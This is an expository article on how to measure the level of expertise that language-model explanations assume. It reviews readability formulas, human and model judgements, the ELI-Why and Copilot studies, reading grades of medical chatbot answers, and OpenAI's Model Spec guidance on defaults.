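# The level of expertise language models assume when they explain something

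## What an explanation assumes about its reader, and how that is measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. People often ask these assistants to explain things without mentioning what they already know, but every explanation is still written at some level. A model's default level is the jargon, depth and background of its explanations when nothing in the conversation indicates the user's expertise. The user cannot follow an explanation if the level is too high, and learns nothing new if it is too low. Researchers have tried to find out which level models use by default, and how readily it changes when a user mentions, for example, being a nurse. Both questions depend on how "level" is defined, because the word can mean several different things.

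A schoolchild who asks why the sky is blue might be told that sunlight is a mixture of colours, that the air bounces the blue part around more than the rest, and that blue light therefore reaches us from every part of the sky. A science undergraduate could be told that air molecules are far smaller than the wavelength of visible light and scatter short wavelengths much more strongly than long ones. The strength of scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength, so blue light at 450 nanometres scatters about four times as strongly as red light at 650. An answer for a physicist could start from the oscillating dipoles that sunlight induces in nitrogen and oxygen, whose radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of the frequency. It would add that the molecules sit at random positions, so their intensities add up instead of cancelling, and that the sky is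 not violet because sunlight contains less violet and the eye responds weakly to it.

These answers differ in vocabulary (jargon), in how far they follow the chain of causes (depth), and in what they expect the reader to know already (background). The child's answer stops at the fact that air scatters blue light more, while the physicist's also explains why. The undergraduate's answer assumes the reader knows what a wavelength is and that colour depends on it.

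A writer can set an explanation's jargon, depth and assumed background knowledge separately, although the three usually rise together. "The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering" has jargon but almost no depth, because it names the mechanism without explaining it. A writer can tell a ten-year-old that light shakes the tiny charges inside the air, that shaken charges give off light of their own, and that quicker shaking makes them give off much more of it. That explanation goes nearly as deep as a physicist's and uses hardly any technical terms. "The air is lumpy, and the lumps are small" uses words every child knows, but it explains the blue sky only to someone who already knows how scattering depends on the size of the object that scatters the light.

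A second confusion, more damaging in the research literature, is between readability, displayed expertise and the assumed reader. Readability is how easy the prose is to read. Displayed expertise is how expert the answer sounds. The assumed reader is the person the explanation would suit, judged by what it defines and what it leaves the reader to supply. A good popular lecture by a physicist, for example, shows a great deal of expertise but assumes very little knowledge.

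An assistant can show much more expertise than it assumes in its user. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. From the assistant's side of the conversation alone, the model rated the assistant as proficient or expert in 77.3% of conversations, but inferred a proficient or expert user in only 22.4%. Quoting only the higher figure could wrongly suggest that Copilot usually writes for experts, because that figure measures the assistant's expertise.

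### Readability formulas

The oldest measures are formulas that need nothing but counts. Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, published his reading-ease score in 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A high score means an easy text. The usual conversion puts 90 to 100 at US fifth grade (age ten or eleven), 60 to 70 at eighth and ninth grade, 30 to 50 at college, and anything under 10 at the level of a professional. Fishburne, Kincaid and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas for Navy Enlisted Personnel*, reworked the score for the US Navy. Their version, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, uses the same two counts and gives a school grade directly:

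grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

In *ELI-WHY*, a collection of 13,392 "why" questions for testing explanations, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) give two sentences about the sky. They suggest that a high-school student might prefer "Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules" and a physics graduate "Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength". The student's sentence has 7 words and 11 syllables, so its reading ease is 206.835 − 7.105 − 132.943, or about 67. The graduate's sentence has 11 words and 21 syllables and scores about 34. A lower score means harder text, so the formula ranks these two sentences as expected. The third row of the table is a sentence from a different part of physics.

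| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading ease | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules | 7 | 11 | 67 | 5.7 |
| Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength | 11 | 21 | 34 | 11.2 |
| A gauge is a choice of phase | 7 | 7 | 115 | −1.1 |

In quantum physics, a gauge is a convention for setting the phase of a wave at each point in space. Only a specialist can follow the sentence "A gauge is a choice of phase", but all seven words have one syllable, so it scores above the top of the conversion table and its grade falls below kindergarten. The lumpy-air sentence scores about 104. Many fields use short words for their hardest ideas, such as flux and spin in physics, tort in law, and hash in computing. Long words can also make a text score as harder than it is, since small children know "grandmother" and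 "watermelon".

Some of this is noise that would average out in a longer text. In a seven-word sentence, one syllable changes the score by 84.6 ÷ 7, or about 12 points, which is more than a whole band of the conversion table. Changing "molecules" to "atoms" in the student's sentence raises the score from 67 to 79, with hardly any change in what a reader must know. The error on short technical words does not average out, so an answer full of them is misjudged at any length. The two formulas also give different grades for the same counts. A reading ease of 67 corresponds to eighth or ninth grade, but the grade formula gives that sentence a level between fifth and sixth. A report that a model "writes at grade 12" therefore means little unless it names the formula.

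Researchers still use readability formulas because they are free and anyone can check the results. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, searched Scopus for peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that measured readability automatically. They found 337 that used formulas and five that prompted a language model. Much of the evidence on the level of models' explanations therefore consists of Flesch scores.

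### Word lists, human judges and model labels

One remedy is to check words against a list of familiar ones instead of counting their syllables. The Dale-Chall formula combines sentence length with the percentage of words outside a list of 3,000 that American fourth-graders know. A simpler measure, the Thing Explainer score, is the share of words outside the 2,000 most common in English. It is named after a book that explains science in simple vocabulary. A list of common words should flag "gauge", but it misses the mathematical senses of "field", "group" and "ring" because they are spelled the same as the everyday words. A rare word also counts as unfamiliar even if the writer defines it.

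Readability formulas based on syllables and those based on word lists can give opposite results. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compares biomedical texts simplified by two language models, Mistral and QWen, with a human benchmark. The human versions were the hardest by the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses syllable counts, at 12.70 against 11.81 for Mistral and 11.45 for QWen. They were the easiest by Dale-Chall, which uses a word list, at 9.40 against 12.30 for Mistral and 12.39 for QWen.

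Human judgement comes closer to the assumed reader. In the ELI-Why study, Joshi and colleagues asked people to take the role of an educator, read a question with its explanation, and say whether the explanation suited someone with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority decided its level. The judges also gave reasons, and *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) sorts those given for 90 of the explanations. Wording was the most common reason, but judges who chose high school or graduate level often cited when students meet the topic in the curriculum, and those who chose elementary often cited examples and analogies. One judge put an answer about the folds of the brain at graduate level partly because it compared them to circuits on a computer chip. The comparison only helps a reader who already knows something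 about such circuits, a requirement that counting syllables would not detect.

The formulas follow these judgements only loosely. Joshi and colleagues measured the association with a correlation ratio, which runs from 0 to 1, and got 0.425 for Flesch reading ease, 0.441 for the Thing Explainer score and 0.324 for Dale-Chall. They take the Flesch figure as good agreement, which seems generous, since the judged level accounts for about 18% of the variation in Flesch scores (0.425 squared). Their highest figure, 0.511, is for estimated reading time, which they compute at a fixed 14.69 milliseconds per character, so it measures only length.

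Length may be a proxy for something else here. Belem and colleagues computed rank correlations (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) between an explanation's word count and its judged level. The correlation was 0.46 for explanations written by GPT-4, but only 0.15 for explanations that people had collected from the web. GPT-4 wrote longer answers for more educated readers, so length and level moved together in its output, but they don't necessarily do so elsewhere.

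The same comparison contains the best evidence that readability is separate from the level of expertise a text assumes. Belem and colleagues tested two small models that other researchers had trained to score text. The first scores clarity, coherence, vocabulary and sentence structure, and its scores had a correlation of 0.00 with the judged level, both for GPT-4's explanations and for the collected ones. The second scores how much expertise a text demands, and its correlations were 0.51 and 0.67, respectively. Belem and colleagues suggest that the clarity scorer put nearly all the explanations in the same class because they were clear and grammatical. Most of what a modern assistant writes would also be clear and grammatical, so a clarity score is close to useless for finding the level of expertise it assumes by default.

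Judges have to guess whether an explanation would suit someone else. Joshi and colleagues also asked readers about themselves. Each reader said whether an explanation contained a concept that was new to them and, if so, whether it connected to something they already knew. An answer to the sky question that relies on an undefined "solar zenith angle" would give a high-school graduate a new concept they couldn't connect to anything they knew, while one about sunlight hitting "little bits of air" would offer them nothing new. This is probably the most direct test of fit, though it relies on readers' own reports and is slow and expensive.

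Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, recorded adults' eye movements to measure reading ease in real time. Readability formulas, commercial scoring systems and leading language models all predicted reading ease poorly, and did worse than the word properties that psychologists commonly use to predict reading times.

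In the newest method, a language model assigns the label. A model can consider the whole text, including whether it defines its terms, so it should do better than a formula on the sentences that formulas get wrong. In the comparison by Belem and colleagues it did, with correlations of up to 0.73. But when Grossman and Chen tried the simplest version of the method on other material, using ten open models, it beat the best formula on only 6 of 14 datasets. Results improved when they gave the model the definitions that the human annotators had used, and the most reliable scores came from combining the model's rating with a formula.

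Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, tested five smaller open models on texts that already carried a school grade or similar level. Their best set-up beat every readability formula tested on Slovene textbooks and on the WeeBit corpus, which sorts English texts by target age. On two collections in which editors had rewritten the same article for several levels, average sentence length alone did better than the best set-up. In one of these, Newsela, the result is partly an artefact, because the editors lower the level largely by shortening sentences. On Newsela the best set-up put the texts in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.79) but seldom hit the exact grade, scoring 0.15 out of 1 on a measure of correct labels across eleven grades. These results support a claim that one explanation is harder than another much better than a claim that a model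 explains at a particular grade by default.

Labels also depend on how the researcher words the prompt. When Thieffry and Martinc removed the definitions of the levels from the prompt, the rank correlation fell for every model they tried this on, in one case from 0.60 to 0.47. Palta and colleagues included definitions of their five labels, from novice to expert, but used the same ones for the user and the assistant. They define a novice as someone who "may ask questions that are vague", which doesn't suit an assistant, whose job is to answer. They checked the labels by hand on 150 conversations and found agreement of 70% or more, but only after merging the five labels into three, because people found five too hard to tell apart. They report no separate figure for the inferred reader, the label closest to the assumed reader.

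### Where a default could come from

Developers make an assistant in stages, and each stage could affect the level of expertise it assumes. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, including encyclopaedia entries, lecture notes and forum replies, each written with some reader in mind. Instruction tuning continues the training on example requests paired with good answers, which also assume some level of expertise. Next, paid raters compare or score answers, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' judgements, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also write guidelines for how the assistant should behave, which can influence the raters, shape the training material or be added to the start of each conversation as standing instructions.

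Four explanations for the level of expertise a model assumes by default are worth considering, though few authors defend any of them outright. The level may fit the typical user, and so serve most of the people who ask. It may instead fit the people who rated answers during training, reflecting what they found impressive or easy to follow. It may be a compromise, a level or mixture of levels that works acceptably for many readers but suits few of them exactly. Or there may be no fixed default because the level depends on the question, so that a question about gauge invariance gets an answer for specialists and one about the colour of the sky gets an answer for anybody.

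## The level models choose when the user says nothing

In the ELI-Why study, Joshi and colleagues compared models' default explanations with ones the same models wrote for particular readers. They put their 13,392 "why" questions to GPT-4 and three smaller models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen 2.5 14B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Each model answered every question four times, with a different prompt each time. Three of the prompts described the user as someone with a basic elementary-school education, a lay person who had finished high school, or someone with a PhD in the field of the question. The default prompt didn't mention the user's education. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its GPT-4 results describe an old model.

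GPT-4 also wrote the questions, working from 50 examples such as "Why do our noses run when we eat spicy food?". Joshi and colleagues kept a question only if three crowd workers all thought they could answer it with some outside help. This removed questions such as "Why is quantum entanglement paradoxical?", so the results apply to everyday questions.

The default prompt also included a statement that the model was an expert in the field and a request for "a concise explanation to the user". People who type "why is the sky blue?" into a chat window give no such instructions. The statement about expertise could make the model's vocabulary harder, and the request for concision presumably makes its answers shorter.

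### How people judged answers written for a given reader

For 400 of the questions, people acting as educators judged the explanations that GPT-4 had tailored to the three readers. Their majority verdict matched the intended reader about 50% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They placed most of the explanations at high-school level.

Texts from the web did much better, matching the intended level 79% of the time. Joshi and colleagues chose these texts themselves, though they describe them as the choices of lay people. Two of them searched separately for each text and agreed on the better one. They took elementary explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", high-school ones from blogs and pages for general readers, and graduate ones from journals. They covered only 40 questions. The gap of 29 percentage points is large, but it compares GPT-4 with texts carefully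 selected from sources that already had different audiences, not with what an ordinary person would write.

Judges placed some of GPT-4's graduate-level explanations at elementary level, including one of why carnivorous plants eat insects. Joshi and colleagues suspected that the questions themselves were the cause, so they checked how closely each one resembled posts on "Explain Like I'm Five". Questions whose high-school or graduate explanations were judged elementary were significantly closer to the forum's posts than other questions were. They suggest that GPT-4 had seen simple answers to such questions in training and gave similar ones. But these questions may have simple answers, or judges may associate the topics with young children, and the comparison can't separate these possibilities.

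In a second study, people judged whether explanations were informative to them. The participants were adults with no formal qualifications, adults with a high-school education, and people with graduate degrees in physics or psychology. Five people from each background judged explanations for each of 40 questions. They started with an explanation at a random level, then got a harder one if it taught them nothing new or an easier one if they couldn't connect the new concept to anything they knew. An explanation that passed both tests counted as informative.

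Physics graduates found an informative explanation at their own level for only 19% of the questions, even though Joshi and colleagues used only GPT-4 explanations that educators had already placed at the intended level. Explanations that the educators considered graduate level were often too basic for actual graduates. One psychology graduate read GPT-4's graduate explanation of why we sleep, which covered memory consolidation and the brain's system for clearing waste, and called it "common knowledge". Specialists may learn little from any explanation of an everyday question, but that can't be the whole reason, because the texts from the web did better with every group and were on average about 20% more informative in relative terms.

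### A pull towards the middle

*Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov, 2024) reports a similar drift towards high-school level in four open models from the Mistral, OpenChat and Llama families. The models decided, for example, whether a tweet was hateful or a health claim was true, and justified each decision in three sentences to a college, high-school, middle-school or sixth-grade student. The justifications' reading-ease scores moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Text for a sixth-grader should score above 80 and text for a college student below 40, but the justifications mostly stayed at medium complexity regardless of the level requested.

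Five annotators with a background in computational linguistics or machine learning then tried to identify the level requested for 200 justifications. They were right 23.7% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They chose high school most often. Their agreement was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even this result is tentative.

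Hsu and colleagues also say that the annotators favoured high-school level, but the ratings by requested level give that claim little support. On a four-point scale, middle-school justifications scored slightly higher than high-school ones, averaging 3.03 against 3.00 for coherence and 2.94 against 2.88 for informativeness.

Such texts may also naturally fall at a middle level. The human-written explanations that came with the health claims scored about 50 on reading ease, and a limit of three sentences leaves little room for a longer explanation for experts or a slower one for children.

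### Is the default a high-school explanation?

In both studies, people judged only explanations from prompts that named a reader, so the case for a high-school default depends on automatic measures. Joshi and colleagues' own averages for GPT-4 don't support their statement that its default explanations "mimic High School explanations in all metrics".

| Measure (GPT-4, 2023 version) | Elementary | High school | Graduate | Default | Default is nearest to |
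| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences | 4.63 | 7.08 | 8.46 | 5.07 | Elementary |
| Words per sentence | 18.43 | 19.17 | 20.00 | 19.35 | High school |
| Reading time (seconds) | 6.36 | 10.57 | 13.93 | 7.81 | Elementary |
| Share of uncommon words (Thing Explainer) | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 | High school |
| Reading ease | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 | High school |
| Linsear Write | 11.67 | 12.15 | 13.21 | 13.16 | Graduate |
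| Dale-Chall | 9.31 | 9.84 | 10.55 | 10.35 | Graduate |
| Explains by process, not purpose | 54.8% | 57.3% | 63.5% | 58.5% | High school |

GPT-4's default answer was nearest to its high-school version on four of the eight measures. It was closer to the elementary version on length, and closer to the graduate version on Dale-Chall and on Linsear Write, a formula that gives triple weight to words of three or more syllables. The default was short but used fairly hard words, a combination that none of the three tailored versions had.

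GPT-4's high-school explanations averaged 45.5 on reading ease and its default ones 41.0, and the usual conversion puts both scores at college level. Even a close match between the two would therefore not have shown that the default suits someone who left education after high school. Individual scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 15 points in every condition, so many default answers were easier to read than the average elementary answer or harder than the average graduate one.

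The other three models fit the claim less well. The table gives their average reading ease, where a lower score means harder text.

| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B version) | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

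Llama's default explanations were slightly harder to read than those it wrote for people with PhDs. The gap was wider on Dale-Chall, where the default scored 10.80 and the PhD version 9.88. Qwen's default was 3 points from its graduate version and almost 9 from its high-school version. DeepSeek's four averages are within 4 points of one another, so it hardly matters which one its default is closest to.

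One possible reason is that the prompt told the model it was an expert. All four prompts did this, but the other three also described a reader, which may have counteracted it. With the default prompt, a model might write like an expert and so display more expertise, without deciding who will read the answer. Testing this would require giving the model only the question, which the study did not do.

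Joshi and colleagues also compared the versions by the words they shared, and the default was most like the elementary and high-school versions. Length could explain part of this, because the graduate explanations were the longest and had more room for words that a short default answer doesn't contain.

### The effect of the subject

The subject of a question affected the reading ease of GPT-4's explanations more than whether they were written for a high-school or a PhD reader. Its default explanations averaged 49.4 on reading ease for questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and 33.7 for all others, which included history, law and sociology. On STEM questions, switching from a high-school reader to one with a PhD lowered reading ease by only 10.4 points, from 53.3 to 42.9. GPT-4's high-school explanations of non-STEM questions, at 38.8, scored as harder than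 its PhD explanations of STEM ones. Llama's default explanations had a similar gap, averaging 42.5 for STEM questions and 26.1 for the rest.

Readability formulas penalise the long abstract nouns common in social and legal topics, even though most adults know many of them. A lower score for an answer about why countries have flags than for one about why Saturn has rings therefore probably doesn't mean that it assumes a better-educated reader. The short extracts that Google displays above its search results also scored higher on scientific questions (57.6) than on the others (49.6). The models' gap was about twice as wide, so the subject's vocabulary probably explains only part of it.

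### Default answers to medical questions

Most measurements of newer models come from medicine, where researchers ask chatbots typical patient questions and compute the reading grade level of the answers. Many compare the result with a common recommendation that patient material be written at a sixth-grade level. In *Guidelines vs. generative AI in CKD patient education*, chatbots received questions about chronic kidney disease with no instructions about style. ChatGPT-4o mini answered at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.3 and Gemini at 9.6, compared with 9.4 for answers from a clinical guideline. The gap was wider for head and neck cancer. *Large Language Models vs. Professional Resources for Post-Treatment Quality-of-Life Questions* reports a grade of 6.9 for professional patient resources, 9.0 for ChatGPT, 11.1 for Gemini and 12.0 for Claude.

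Newer models do not obviously write at a lower grade level. *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots* puts answers about postpartum depression at grade 12.6 for ChatGPT-5, 12.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is the level of someone finishing school or in the first years of university. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, answers from Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 had a reading ease of about 50, on the border between high school and college, while those from Qwen3-Max were harder to read, at 30.

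Some studies found even higher reading levels. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) found that GPT-5 averaged grade 16.9 and Claude 14.3 on MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers, when the prompt contained only the question. Both wrote harder prose than the physicians did. *Comparative Evaluation of Responses from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4* reports a median reading ease of only 8.3, in the professional band, for Claude Sonnet 4's answers to questions about mishaps in root canal treatment.

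Other results are much lower. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports averages close to grade 7 for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on questions about recovery from spinal surgery. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), ChatGPT averaged grade 8.8 on patients' psychiatric questions, while two specialist medical systems, MIND and OpenEvidence, averaged 11.2 and 11.8. Systems for medical use may assume a medical reader, but the grades alone can't confirm that.

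The table lists these studies alongside three others: *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, *Readability of AI-Generated Patient Information on Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists* (a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs), and *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*. The retina study used ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3, so its figures for those two models are also out of date.

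| Topic | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Text by professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lumbar fusion | 7.1 | 6.8 | 7.2 | – |
| Head and neck cancer | 9.0 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Kidney disease | 11.3 | 9.6 | – | 9.4 |
| Lung cancer | 11.8 | 10.9 | 11.2 | – |
| Postpartum depression | 12.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | – |
| GLP-1 drugs | 13.1 | 10.2 | – | – |
| Retina (medians) | 17.7 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 13.3 |

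ChatGPT's reading grade differs by more than ten between the top and bottom rows, while chatbots in the same row differ by at most five. The rows differ in topic, model version and prompt, any of which could matter. Differences between brands are mostly inconsistent, although Claude wrote harder prose than Gemini in all five rows that include both, by only 0.3 of a grade on lung cancer. Whether ChatGPT or Gemini is harder to read varies between rows. Gemini was the hardest of five chatbots on irritable bowel syndrome (median grade 14.4) in *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, and again on rectal prolapse (13.5) in a paper with the same main title. It was also the hardest of three on bunions in *Evaluating the reliability, quality, and readability of AI-generated patient education*. DeepSeek was the easiest of those three, but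 the hardest of four on postpartum depression. Anyone claiming that one company's assistant writes at a higher level than another's should at least name the versions and the topic.

Part of the variation comes from the names of the conditions. "Postpartum depression" has two words and six syllables. A hundred-word answer that uses the phrase five times has 20 more syllables than it would if each use were two one-syllable words, which raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 11.8 × 0.2, or about 2.4. A patient who has asked about postpartum depression already knows the phrase, so the extra 2.4 grades aren't evidence of whether they can follow the answer. Layout can also raise the grade if a program treats a whole bulleted list as one very long sentence.

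Small changes to the prompt can have a large effect on the level a model chooses. In one comparison in *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?*, prompting Claude for empathy lowered the reading level of its answers by 7.9 grades, even though a request for empathy doesn't specify one. A study whose prompt mentions patients or asks for a kind tone may therefore report a much lower default level than one that submits only the question.

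Doctors also often write above a sixth-grade reading level. Retina specialists' answers had a median grade of 13.3, and physicians answering patients on the site iCliniq averaged 12.5. The chatbots compare badly with text that professionals prepared for patients, such as the head and neck cancer resources, but much less badly with doctors' replies. The chatbots' high grades may therefore partly reflect how medical experts write when nobody edits their answers for a lay reader.

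### Law, and the reader behind the score

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 current models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,042 legal questions, all written by law students or the project's legal team. It applied readability formulas adapted to Spanish to the free-text answers. But a question in a lawyer's vocabulary suggests a reader with legal training, so the scores probably reflect how models answer lawyers more than how they answer a tenant with a problem.

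These scores don't directly measure whom an answer would suit. In the lung cancer study, experts also rated how readable the answers were. Their ratings fell as the Flesch-Kincaid grade rose, as expected, but the correlations were only between −0.29 and −0.34, which means the grade accounted for about 8% to 12% of the variation in the ratings' rank order. The experts were also guessing how readable the answers would be for patients.

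Counting jargon separately helps somewhat. For *REPQA*, a set of 533 health questions from lay people, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report both the grade and the share of words in the answers that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms. An answer with short sentences and many medical terms would do well on the grade but badly on this measure. But a word list doesn't show whether the answer defines "hypoxia" or leaves the reader to look it up.

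Readability formulas place most default answers between the last years of high school and university, with easier and harder exceptions in medicine. It is much less certain how much expertise those answers assume in the reader. The 77% figure for Copilot describes only how expert the assistant sounded. The learner study in ELI-Why used a method that could measure the assumed level, but only on explanations tailored to a stated reader.

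## The view that the default fits the typical user

An explanation written for someone between the end of high school and university may suit most people who use chat assistants. On this view, an assistant that knows nothing about the person asking writes for the most common kind of user. Specialists have to ask for a more advanced explanation and beginners for a simpler one, but most people get a usable one without giving any instructions.

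Companies have good reasons to want a default that fits the typical user. Many users won't know how to ask for a different level, and those who do will find it tiresome to ask every time. Companies can also see what people ask and how they react to the answers, and they write guidelines for what a model should do when a user doesn't specify something. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly describes such a process, which makes it the closest the view has to a proponent. The further claim that the resulting level matches what a typical user knows is a hypothesis based on OpenAI's statements.

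"Typical user" here means the typical user of a whole product. If it meant the typical person who asks a particular question, the view would become the claim that the question determines the assumed level of expertise, because people who ask about tensors differ from people who ask about cooking.

### What OpenAI writes about defaults

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer of an app has specified a preference. Defaults are meant to make behaviour predictable, so that people don't need to write "a bespoke instruction set every time". Users can still ask for a different depth, tone or format.

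In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks guidelines below user instructions. Contextual cues, background knowledge or earlier conversations can override a guideline even if the user never mentions it. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI counts tone and style among the guidelines, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. The level of an explanation seems closer to style than to truthfulness. If OpenAI treats it that way, a nurse who writes in clinical terms should get a clinical answer without asking for one.

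OpenAI illustrates why it writes down defaults with the case of a user who asks for code and gives no other guidance. The assistant has to choose between a detailed explanation and a reply that will "simply deliver runnable code". A model could in theory work out the answer from general principles, but OpenAI considers this impractical to do on the fly and says it makes behaviour less predictable. A student would probably want the explanation and a working programmer only the code, so the better default depends on which of them asks more often, which the example doesn't show. OpenAI also acknowledges that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

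On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a revised Model Spec that "retires most detailed style guidance", according to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this because a model should adapt the way it answers to each user's preferences, judging them from the user's feedback and context.

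In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi compared the new Model Spec with the previous version and found that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. The new version adds several pages on using context and a user's history. The model should adjust to the information it has about the user, but not overgeneralise or override the details of a request. A model told that a user is a nurse would presumably give a more advanced answer about blood pressure, but not about car repair.

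OpenAI's revised guidelines give less support to the typical-user view, because OpenAI now emphasises adapting to the individual. But a model must still choose a level when a stranger asks a first question. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address", and a stranger's question is often one of these. With less written guidance on style, the choice of level depends more on what the model learned in training. OpenAI also says that current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

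None of these statements specifies a reader's education or expertise. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces principles for users aged 13 to 17, but they concern safe and age-appropriate behaviour, not how much a teenager knows about a subject. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, so it can't establish how Anthropic or Google choose their defaults.

OpenAI doesn't always know who its users are, because other companies build its models into their own products through its API. In such cases, OpenAI writes, the assistant can't determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. A default can't fit the typical user of a tax app or a homework app if the model has no information about which one it is running in.

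### How users' reactions reach the default

Besides influencing defaults through written guidelines, users can prompt companies to change their models by giving feedback. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe several such changes. OpenAI wrote that its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, which concerned tone, relevance and conversational flow, "directly reflects user feedback in these areas". A February update to GPT-5.2 Instant aimed for clearer answers to how-to questions, with the most important information first. In May, OpenAI said an update had made GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read, with fewer overly long answers.

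The clearest example of a default set by common preference is thinking time, or how long a model works on a problem before it answers. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the settings, including the standard one, because "we observed users prefer faster responses". Users who want longer thinking can select another setting. The level of explanations could work the same way, with a default for the majority and a simple way for everyone else to change it. OpenAI does not mention explanations in its notes on thinking time, so this is only an analogy.

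For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, and it changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements it found. Such a survey can reveal what people value in an assistant, but not how much they know about the subjects they ask about.

Feedback has a similar weakness, because it records what users like, which may not be what they can follow. Someone could enjoy a polished answer about interest rates without noticing that they couldn't explain it to anyone else. A company that responded perfectly to its feedback might therefore end up with a default that suits its typical user's tastes but not their knowledge. The people who send feedback may also differ from those who don't.

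Some of the detail in default answers was there to help the model rather than the reader. An older guideline in the Model Spec advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI lists this among policies that made up for the limited intelligence of earlier models, and says that newer ones learn the behaviour in training. A long worked solution from an older assistant might look as if it was written for a beginner, even if its main purpose was to help the model get the right answer.

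### Who asked Copilot, and whom the answers suited

Testing this view requires comparing users' expertise with the expertise their answers assume. Palta and colleagues made this comparison in their study of Bing Copilot. They randomly sampled 677,801 conversations from June 2024 in which the user and the assistant had each written at least twice. They then drew 25,033 of these that were mainly in English and on topics where expertise matters.

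GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, judged the user's expertise from the user's messages. It used only the assistant's messages to judge the expertise of the assistant and of the inferred user, who stands in for the assumed reader.

| Label | Assistant | User | User inferred from the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 42.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Proficient | 34.9% | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| Intermediate | 1.7% | 16.7% | 37.2% |
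| Beginner | 3.7% | 12.6% | 14.7% |
| Novice | 17.3% | 63.9% | 25.7% |

The typical user in this sample was a novice. Copilot sounded proficient or expert in 77.3% of conversations and displayed more expertise than the user in 80.1%. Neither figure counts against the typical-user view, because both measure displayed expertise, not the level of expertise that Copilot's explanations assumed.

The inferred user is harder to reconcile with this view. The most common label for inferred users was intermediate, two steps above the most common label for actual users. The inferred level was higher than the user's own in 57.4% of conversations, lower in 4.23%, and the same in about 38%. If the five labels are numbered from 1 to 5, actual users average 1.7 and inferred users 2.6, so on average the answers suited someone almost one step more expert than the person who received them.

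Copilot overestimated users' expertise more often (57.4%) than it underestimated it (4.23%), partly because the scale has no level below novice. It could not underestimate the 63.9% of users who were novices, and it underestimated about one in eight of the others. But the scale can't explain the whole gap. Only 25.7% of conversations had answers that suggested a novice, so in at least 38.2% of all conversations, Copilot seemed to be writing for someone more expert than the novice it was answering.

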